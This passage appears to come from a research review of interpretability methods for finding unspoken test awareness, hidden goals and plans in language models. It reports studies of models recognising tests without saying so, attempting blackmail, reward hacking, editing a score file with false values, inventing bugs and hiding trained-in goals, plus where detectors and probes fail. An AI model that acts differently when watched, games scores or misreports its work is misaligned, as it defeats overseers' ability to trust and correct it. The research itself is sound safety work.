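The remainder is also a mixture of everything that distinguished the prompts about one concept from the others, including things that may have little to do with the concept. When the researchers scaled it to a fixed size, only part of the push may have gone towards the concept, so the comparison could underestimate how much the model uses representations outside the J-space.

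The main limitation for non-lexical concepts is that these experiments used things with names, such as sports, countries and animals. They compare two parts of the representation of a nameable concept. The results in the table don't rule out that a concept with no name might lie almost entirely outside the J-space and still affect behaviour. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with the template lens shows that a concept without its own token can determine an answer, although people do have a name for that concept.

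### Tasks that do not depend on the word

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language, such as Spanish, and replaced the J-lens direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French* across the tokens of a question about the passage. When asked for the language, the model said French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. They also found behaviour that the J-lens directions did not control.

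The same swap had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, and it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages. The word *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the readout did not show which ones depended on it. The model did not need the label to write Spanish, but it may have kept taking the language from the passage itself, since the researchers changed only the tokens of the question.

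In one task, the model continued text with lines of fixed width. The count never shows up in the lens during this task, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break.

When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and number tokens now appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Number tokens appeared at even more positions, although the model never output a number. They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

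The model therefore has the count available in every case but expresses it in number words only when the task requires them. Moving the count along its curve changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, so a representation with no readable word can control behaviour.

A broader ablation had similar results. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words among the ten most likely next tokens. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-hop prompts fell to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate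 results internally.

### Why number swaps fail

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would work for several questions. For example, after they replaced *France* with *China*, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried four categories, each with four questions and twelve swaps per question. Swaps on number words are harder to interpret.

The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps were the most reliable, month swaps worked some of the time, animal swaps rarely worked, and all 48 number swaps failed. A swap was more likely to succeed if the original activation pointed strongly towards the original word, and for number words it pointed there only weakly.

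That weakness fits both explanations the researchers left open. The computation may happen outside the J-space, or the model's representation of a number may not match the token's direction. If they don't match, the swap changed something other than the model's representation of the number.

Numbers don't always behave this way. On the arithmetic prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", swapping the computed values 21 and 42 worked, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. Swapping the 7 raised the probability of the implied answer without making it the model's first choice. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into *doubled*, and the researchers suggest that it may have partly combined the plus sign and the 7 as well. No single token means "add seven", so the J-lens would have no word for that operation.

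A direction that represents an operation, such as adding 7, would be a good example of a non-lexical concept, but so far its existence is only a suggestion. An investigator could test it by averaging activations over many problems that add 7, subtracting the average for problems that add 5, and then subtracting this difference from the activations on a problem that adds 7. If the answer fell by 2, the direction would represent the operation, even though the lens has no word for it. The same method could help explain the failed number swaps. If directions taken from averages worked where the token directions had failed, the likely cause would be that the token directions were misaligned with the ones the model uses.

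### Vectors learned by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a different kind of evidence, because training finds a direction only by its effect on the output, without anyone selecting it for readability. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on data from which it had to infer something unstated. For example, the model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to identify the city. It also learned inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3*x* + 2, that was given a made-up name, and had to describe the function. In another task, it learned to consistently choose either risky or safe options.

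The researchers trained a small add-on to a single layer and recorded what it added to the model at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about Nelson and Trafalgar. The additions almost always lay along the same line, so the fine-tuning had mostly learned to add one vector. For the function task, adding an extracted vector to the original model reproduced some of the learned behaviour, though less reliably than the fine-tuning.

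Some of these vectors were interpretable with the logit lens. The one for safe choices gave *cautious*, *lowering* and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also *clarinet*, which is unexplained. The vector for Tokyo, which gave *teger*, *URI*, *engender* and *arrer*, was not interpretable, and neither were the vectors for the functions.

Tokyo is a common name, so these odd tokens probably come from a failure of the lens, not an unnamed concept. The function is a better example of one, since no token means "multiply by three and add two". But the best layer for it was layer 2, where the logit lens rarely gives sensible results. A lens that works better in early layers might find some related words.

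The same experiments show that successful steering does not identify the model's own direction for a concept. The researchers trained vectors for one function several times from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. These vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name. Quite different directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, and the unmodified model may use none of them in ordinary text.

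### When vocabulary alignment predicts success

The fine-tuning results suggest that a direction can work without readable tokens. Still, Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that readability predicts success well. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, Billa measured how often the logit lens gave the correct answer at each layer, then steered with a difference of means and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across concepts, the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

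At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where the lens could sometimes read the answer, a steering vector for Paris made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where the lens never could, the vector had no effect. A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing, so high probe accuracy is a poor reason to expect steering to work.

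The correlation is partly built into the test, because every correct answer was a single token and Billa measured success by that token's probability, which comes from the same unembedding that the logit lens uses. Many concepts also scored about zero on both measures. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The method helps predict whether steering will produce a particular word, but it is little help with a concept that affects behaviour without favouring any one word.

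Emotion is somewhat like a concept with no word in the output vocabulary, because a joyful passage need not contain "joy". In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered three models that process text, sound and images, and used a separate classifier to rate the emotional tone of the models' text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering had its largest average effect around layer 19, and a probe for emotion reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20. The emotion's name typically ranked around 10,000th or lower in the logit lens until layer 23, where it entered the top 50.

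Steering worked best before the logit lens could read the name, which seems to contradict Billa's result. The results probably differ because the studies defined success differently. Steering at layer 19 can make a passage happier through many different words, whereas Billa's test required one particular token. If that is right, a poor lens readout is weaker evidence about whether one can steer a suspicion or a plan, since those also show up in many different words.

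To explain the order, the researchers suggest that steering works once the representation is stable but before the model has committed to a token. This would explain why steering had almost no effect in the late layers. However, the gap between layers 19 and 20 is too small to be strong evidence, and they measured the full sequence in only one model. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the best layer for probing was at 29% of the depth and the best layer for steering was at 54%. The two layers differ in all three models, so probe accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose a steering layer.

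The headline 26-fold difference overstates the effect of the layer because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering Qwen at four middle layers together raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, while steering only at layer 27, the best layer for probing, raised it by 0.02. A random direction at layer 27 also raised it by 0.02. Steering only at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27, but even this ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero.

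A separate language model, used as a judge, rated the text as still fluent, and accuracy on mathematics problems did not fall. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 5.6 to 8.4.

### What follows when nothing changes

If an investigator ablates a direction that seems to represent suspicion and the model behaves as before, the model may still use the concept. The result shows only that removing that direction, at those layers and positions, did not change that behaviour by a detectable amount.

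The experiment may have been too small. If the 48 number swaps were independent, the true success rate could have been as high as about 6% even though none succeeded. For joy at layer 27, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to +0.13, which nearly includes the effect measured at layer 18. Only a larger test of every layer showed convincingly that the late layers did little.

The direction may also be wrong or incomplete. A token's direction can miss the model's own representation, as may have happened with the number words, and if the model represents the concept along a curve, removing one straight direction leaves much of it in place. Even with the right direction, later layers may rebuild the concept from the rest of the activation, or attention may bring it back from an earlier position. This kind of rebuilding does happen, since swaps of the remainder in the two-hop experiment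 worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. Intervening at all positions and across a range of layers makes rebuilding less likely but does more damage to everything else.

A null result is most informative when the same intervention changes something else. The swap from Spanish to French changed the model's answers about the language, which showed that the swap worked, so its failure to change the continuation is evidence about how the model writes Spanish. The failed number swaps had no such comparison, because at normal strength they changed none of the model's answers to the four questions about number words.

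An investigator can't ask the model to report an unnamed concept by name, but may be able to test for its use through some other behaviour. If ablating a direction thought to represent suspicion left the model's answers unchanged but made it stop checking whether a file was real, that would show that the direction affects the checking. It would also be reasonable to conclude that the answers don't depend on the direction, at least at the layers tested.

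## Finding a model's recognition that it is being tested

Asking a model whether it suspects a test is a poor way to find out, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion. Developers have therefore mostly counted unprompted statements such as "this looks like a test", using a second language model to search for them in the reasoning that the first model writes before its answer.

That count has become less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A model that mentions evaluation less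 often may therefore be recognizing it less often, or recognizing it more often without saying so.

### What "fake" and "fictional" pick out

The lens returned *fake* and *fictional* while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail scenario. The thought "this is a test" has several parts: the situation is made up, someone made it up to see what the model would do, and nothing real depends on the outcome. *Fake* and *fictional* express only the first part. They would also describe a novel, which isn't a test, and they wouldn't describe the problems in a mathematics benchmark, which is one.

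Other readouts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that *fake* is only weak evidence that a model has recognized a test. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, *fake* ranked near the top, along with *injection* and *fraud*. The model had noticed the fabrication but seems to have attributed it to an attacker rather than an examiner. In another transcript, *fake* appeared as Opus 4.6 was about to add an invented bug to a codebase, and the word referred to the model's own plan.

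These words are therefore better treated as related to the concept than as the concept itself. *Scenario* is a little closer because it suggests that someone set the situation up, but people also use it for business forecasts. An investigator could check how specific these words are by running the lens on short stories, scam emails and openly announced exams. If *fake* rises on the first two but not on the third, it tracks falsity.

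### Probes and exam formats

A probe needs only examples of tests and of ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the difference between a model's mean activations on the two. It used six training sets and made one probe per layer for each set, which gave 480 probes for a model with 80 layers. The researchers kept the probe from each training set with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels texts as testing or deployment. They compared these probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of probe to open models of different sizes.

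Those controls don't cover the most obvious shortcut, which is recognizing benchmark questions because they look like exam questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested for this by rewriting deployment prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

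Training on paired prompts, which separated format from context, cut the error to 7.2%. The new probe also correctly classified every evaluation question written in a casual style. But neither probe flagged prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Perhaps the model doesn't recognise those prompts as tests, or the probe learned a notion of "test" that covers only quizzes.

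*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared open models' answers about a text with their activations. Models that could tell tests from deployment on chat transcripts largely failed when the researchers swapped the formats, with a best AUROC of 0.622. Even after a neutral rewrite of the dataset's questions, 13 of 36 models could no longer make the distinction in their answers. A probe trained on the original format still scored at least 0.98 after the rewrite, so the models kept the distinction internally even when their answers no longer reflected it. However, a neutral rewrite can leave plenty of exam-like features for a probe to detect.

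The same researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter model along such a direction at several layers. This changed its performance on three tasks, including how often it complied with harmful requests, while steering along random directions had no effect. The model therefore uses something along that direction, whatever we call it.

Matched prompts are a cleaner starting point. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each matched in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair reads like a user asking for help, and the other refers to something like a benchmark or test. The probe can't use the exam format as a shortcut, but it could learn to detect any mention of testing, so a teacher's request for help writing an exam might set it off. Adding such requests to the deployment examples would be an easy fix.

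### Descriptions on benchmarks and in real use

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question that could suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and later studied it on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens of the model's response from each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each token. A grader model then flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested.

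In one blackmail transcript, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic, the method flagged recognition of a test in 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It did so in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated that it was in a test.

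The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had picked up the topic of testing rather than the model's recognition that it was being tested.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, 26% of transcripts would have at least one. A rate of 26% could therefore come from a thought that appears at very few tokens, or from a small rate of errors by the NLA or the grader. The low rate on real conversations is some evidence against errors, but those conversations also look less like benchmarks, so they may be less likely to trigger such errors.

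The method also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the simple search for open statements. One reason is that 50 tokens chosen at random from a response of several thousand rarely fall within the relevant passage. More worryingly, even tokens right next to an explicit statement gave descriptions with no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

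Nobody can directly observe a model's belief that it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

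They also steered the model with a direction computed from the difference between prompts that announced a test and matched prompts that didn't. The flag rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. This check is weaker than the rewriting because the direction came from text about testing, so the descriptions might mention testing for that reason alone.

The hardest part was writing rules for the grader that separated references to a test from descriptions of a format. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This suggests that the grader applied the rules consistently, but not that a model which recognises a GPQA-style question thinks it is being tested,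 since a student could have pasted the question in. The blackmail description is better evidence of suspicion because it attributes a purpose to someone.

### Two words as a detector

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens as a detector. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to *fictional* and *simulation*, minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as *recipe* and *guitar*. They computed it at the start of the model's turns in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, which gave about 94,000 positions. An NLA-based method had flagged 198 of these, and the score distinguished them from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

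That is good agreement for two words, but the scores would work poorly as an alarm. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 6,500 unflagged ones. Some of those might be real cases that the NLA missed, but without labels nobody can tell how many.

The score responded to the same changes as the NLA. Steering moved it in the expected direction on all six evaluations, and the realistic rewrites lowered it on all eleven, clearly so on eight. The score was less reliable at separating evaluations from real use. Twelve of the sixteen evaluations scored above Claude Code sessions, but only ten scored above claude.ai conversations. One likely reason is that people ask chatbots for stories, which would raise *fictional* even when there is no test. Another is that a genuine science question in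 a benchmark contains nothing that suggests fiction or simulations.

Agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the model suspects a test, because an NLA, unlike a lens, can describe a suspicion that isn't there. However, both methods could be responding to an artificial writing style. The realistic rewrites don't rule this out, because they change both the style and, probably, the model's beliefs.

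### Suppressing the related words

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the recognition affects behaviour. Without intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 71% of runs of the blackmail scenario, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When they suppressed a group of token directions related to artificiality, the stated recognition fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. If the suppression had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the suppressed group would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs came from only six prompts, though, so the result may depend on this scenario.

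The experiment supports the conclusion that something those directions carry helped to prevent blackmail in these runs. With the directions suppressed, the model still declined in the large majority of runs, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so the experiment doesn't suggest that it behaved well mainly because it recognized that it was being tested.

The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because suppressing a word's direction can stop the model from saying the word, as happened with "France" in the later layers. The model might still represent the situation as a test without being able to say so. The blackmail attempts suggest that more than vocabulary changed, but they could also have resulted from changes in the written reasoning, since a model that never writes "this is a test" can't build on that sentence later.

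Researchers disagree about how much such sentences affect models' behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding or removing the sentences changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open models.

The suppressed directions also may not contain the whole concept. The researchers chose words that the lens could read, so any part of the model's suspicion that doesn't point towards a token would have remained. That part could have contributed to the runs in which the model still declined.

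The group may also have been too broad. If *fake* stands for falsity in general, suppressing it might make a model less skeptical of everything, including the shutdown email. One test is whether suppression makes the model worse at spotting scam emails in a task unrelated to evaluation. If it does, the directions represent doubt in general, including but not limited to the suspicion of being tested.

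### A model that marks its own recognition

None of these experiments had labels for whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such labels using a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known property. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training then removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

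With a system prompt that identified the model as one of this family, § appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but in only 5.0% on HarmBench. Adding that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. Adding that it was not an evaluation lowered the MMLU rate to 0.1%, although the questions still looked like exam questions, so the symbol doesn't simply mark their format. The model may still be repeating the system prompt rather than judging for itself whether it is being tested.

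The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used ten probes, 22 scores based on the J-lens, and activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what § means. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, using activations from just before the reasoning began. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets are for studying evaluation awareness.

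| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| J-lens score | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The BBH column is not very informative, because the prompt's first word alone ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On Triggers, no method was clearly better than guessing. The figures are also slightly inflated, because each row shows the best of several versions, chosen after the results were known.

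This is the most direct test of these detectors so far, and they did badly. The label may be partly responsible. Across prompts, the symbol tended to appear where the original Qwen model had remarked on a question's test-like form (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where it had suspected the motive behind a request (−0.09). On two sets of agent tasks, the symbol stayed rare, at 6.3% and 0.4%, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so the model presumably had that information but left out the symbol. If the same thing happened on the four sets in the table, a detector that correctly found recognition would have received a lower score for it. The training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would put methods built on the original model at a disadvantage.

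One contrast in the results is harder to attribute to the label. A direction computed from evaluation and deployment prompts had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet steering along it raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate to 0.2%. Evidently, steering along a direction can push a model towards treating a prompt as a test even when the direction can't be used to detect when the model does so without steering.

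### From recognition to behaviour

A model can represent that a text looks like a test without believing that it is one, and it can believe that the text is a test without acting differently. Most of the detectors above can't distinguish these cases. Changing what a model is told and observing what it does gives some evidence about whether the belief affects its behavior.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models on long agent tasks that involve warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed the success rate substantially,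 in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The concept that affects behaviour may therefore be closer to "this tests whether I respect a restriction", which is even harder to express in a single token than "this is a test".

Tentative results from a small experiment on a newer model seem to conflict with this, but they may have another explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The line also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint about the objective. Testing a prompt that mentioned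 only a benchmark would separate the two explanations.

The newest models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports recognition in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A transcript counts only if a judge model finds that internal readouts connect the recognition to a concrete choice, so these figures leave out recognition that has no visible effect. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices changed, or by how much, so a reader can't tell whether the safety results make the model look better or worse than it is.

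## Finding goals and plans

Goals and plans concern what a model will do later, whereas recognising that it is being tested concerns its present situation. People use "goal" and "plan" loosely, so it helps to define each by tests that a model could fail.

A goal here is something in the model that pushes its behaviour the same way across different situations. Suppose a model recommends bottled water in answers about hiking, cooking and childcare. If removing one direction from its activations stops the recommendations in all three, that direction carries something like a goal. A plan is fixed before the steps it governs, and changing the plan changes those steps.

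*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for a plan. The representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent *Austin*, and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

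### A model trained to please flawed graders

Hidden goals are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows which ones are there. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained their organism to believe that reward models share a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The organism learned to satisfy these biases and hide this. The researchers then tested whether auditing teams could discover the goal, with or without access to the model's internals.

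*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports how often the J-lens showed *reward* or *bias* among the top 25 tokens in this organism's middle layers at the start of its responses. The words appeared most often on prompts where one of the biases applied, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, but only slightly less often on "Tell me about yourself" and on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The J-lens showed neither word on any prompt in a baseline model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the organism.

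This result meets half of the test for a goal. The words appear across situations, but the comparison used only readouts, so it doesn't show that they influence the answers. To test that, an investigator would have to remove the two directions and see whether chocolate still appears in the recipes.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind on a different trained-in trait. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Although nobody asked for a reflection in these tests, the training lowered the average dishonesty score of the model's progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score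 to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. The same experiment with *reward* and *bias* would give much better evidence of a goal than the readouts do.

### Four checkpoints of a reward-hacking model

MacDiarmid and colleagues built a second organism that learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They first fine-tuned a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, during which it cheated often and began to misbehave in other ways. Finally, safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

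Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them. They gave all four checkpoints 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as *fake*, *trick* and *secretly* reached the J-lens's top ten. One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers. When the researchers made each response begin with "I", the baseline's readout at that word contained *code*, *request* and *prompt*, while the readouts from the other three checkpoints contained *fake*, *secretly*, *fraud* and *deliberately*.

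Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model's "malicious goal was evident" even when the model wasn't acting on it. Such readings are less secure because the deception words were already common in the first of the three stages, before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating.

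These words can therefore appear in a model's readout because it was trained on the topic, whether or not it has the corresponding aim. But reinforcement learning on coding strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which suggests that the topic is not the whole explanation. A model trained on documents that describe the same tricks but condemn them would be a useful control. The first organism needs a similar control, since its training also taught it about reward models and their biases.

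None of the checkpoints showed the signal on prompts that didn't involve coding. This fits the organism's misbehaviour, which was also specific to coding, but an auditor who tried only chat questions would have missed the signal.

### What a list of words leaves out

Even if the words reflect an aim, they don't show whose aim it is. *Reward* and *bias* fit "I will exploit the graders' biases", "I must not exploit them" and "this user may ask about biased graders". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think the model may well organise its concepts into roles and relations that the lens can't show.

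Readers have to supply much of the meaning of the lens's words in transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens gave *realistic* as the model decided to make the edit and *manipulation* as it typed the false values. The researchers think *realistic* probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. *Manipulation* could be part of the same intention or the model's assessment of its actions.

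In another transcript, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The word *hiding* appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it can't have referred to the replacement. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A reader who hadn't seen the prompt could easily have taken *hiding* for a plan to deceive.

Another approach is to make a model act against a suspected aim and look for signs of conflict. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected. *BUT* appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards. It was much weaker when they committed the model to its preferred option, to a factual error, or to a choice that made no sense for the person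 described. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so its text gave little sign of the conflict.

*BUT* doesn't name the preference, so the same test might work for an aim that no token names. The investigator would still have to guess which actions go against that aim.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Plans are easiest to test when they concern a particular word, such as the last word of a line of poetry, which the rest of the line has to lead up to. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened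 at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example where the plan also changes an earlier word. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed *fight* at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped the directions for *fight* and *light*, the line ended with "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" meets the condition for backward planning.

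But it does so over a distance of only one word. "Morning light" is a common phrase, so the *light* direction may favour "morning" without the model having planned the whole line. A swap that changed the subject or verb at the beginning of the line would be more convincing.

### Short plans and rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the shortest possible plans in the Qwen-3 family. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five corrected many of the failures.

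The models seem to use intermediate features to select "an", rather than having the "accountant" features raise its score directly. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explains less well why Qwen-3 chose "is" in "there is 1 dog left" to fit a number it had not yet written.

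Rhymes gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model showed forward planning. When the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original words did.

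These rhyme features are also an example of a plan that isn't a word. The model represented the sound "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and many words would have fit. An investigator who looked only for a planned word could miss such a plan.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can read at the line break with what models use there. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word in three families of open models, and the signal at the line break grew with model size. They then replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this swap produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, and five attention heads carried most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect, although the probes could read the rhyme there. Both models kept taking the rhyme from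 the last word of the first line.

Some smaller models may use the line break too. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the break after the first line but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not show this pattern, and steering at its line break does not change the rhyme.

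Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word's feature at that position made the next line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Replacing the whole activation at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. Planning a whole line in advance may therefore require a larger model, though size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from Llama-3.1-70B.

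### Prediction or plan

One could object that this lookahead is only prediction of likely text. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though counting by twos needs no planning. The J-lens is especially open to this objection because it measures which words an activation makes more likely later. *Fight* at the start of a line may be a forecast that the model never uses.

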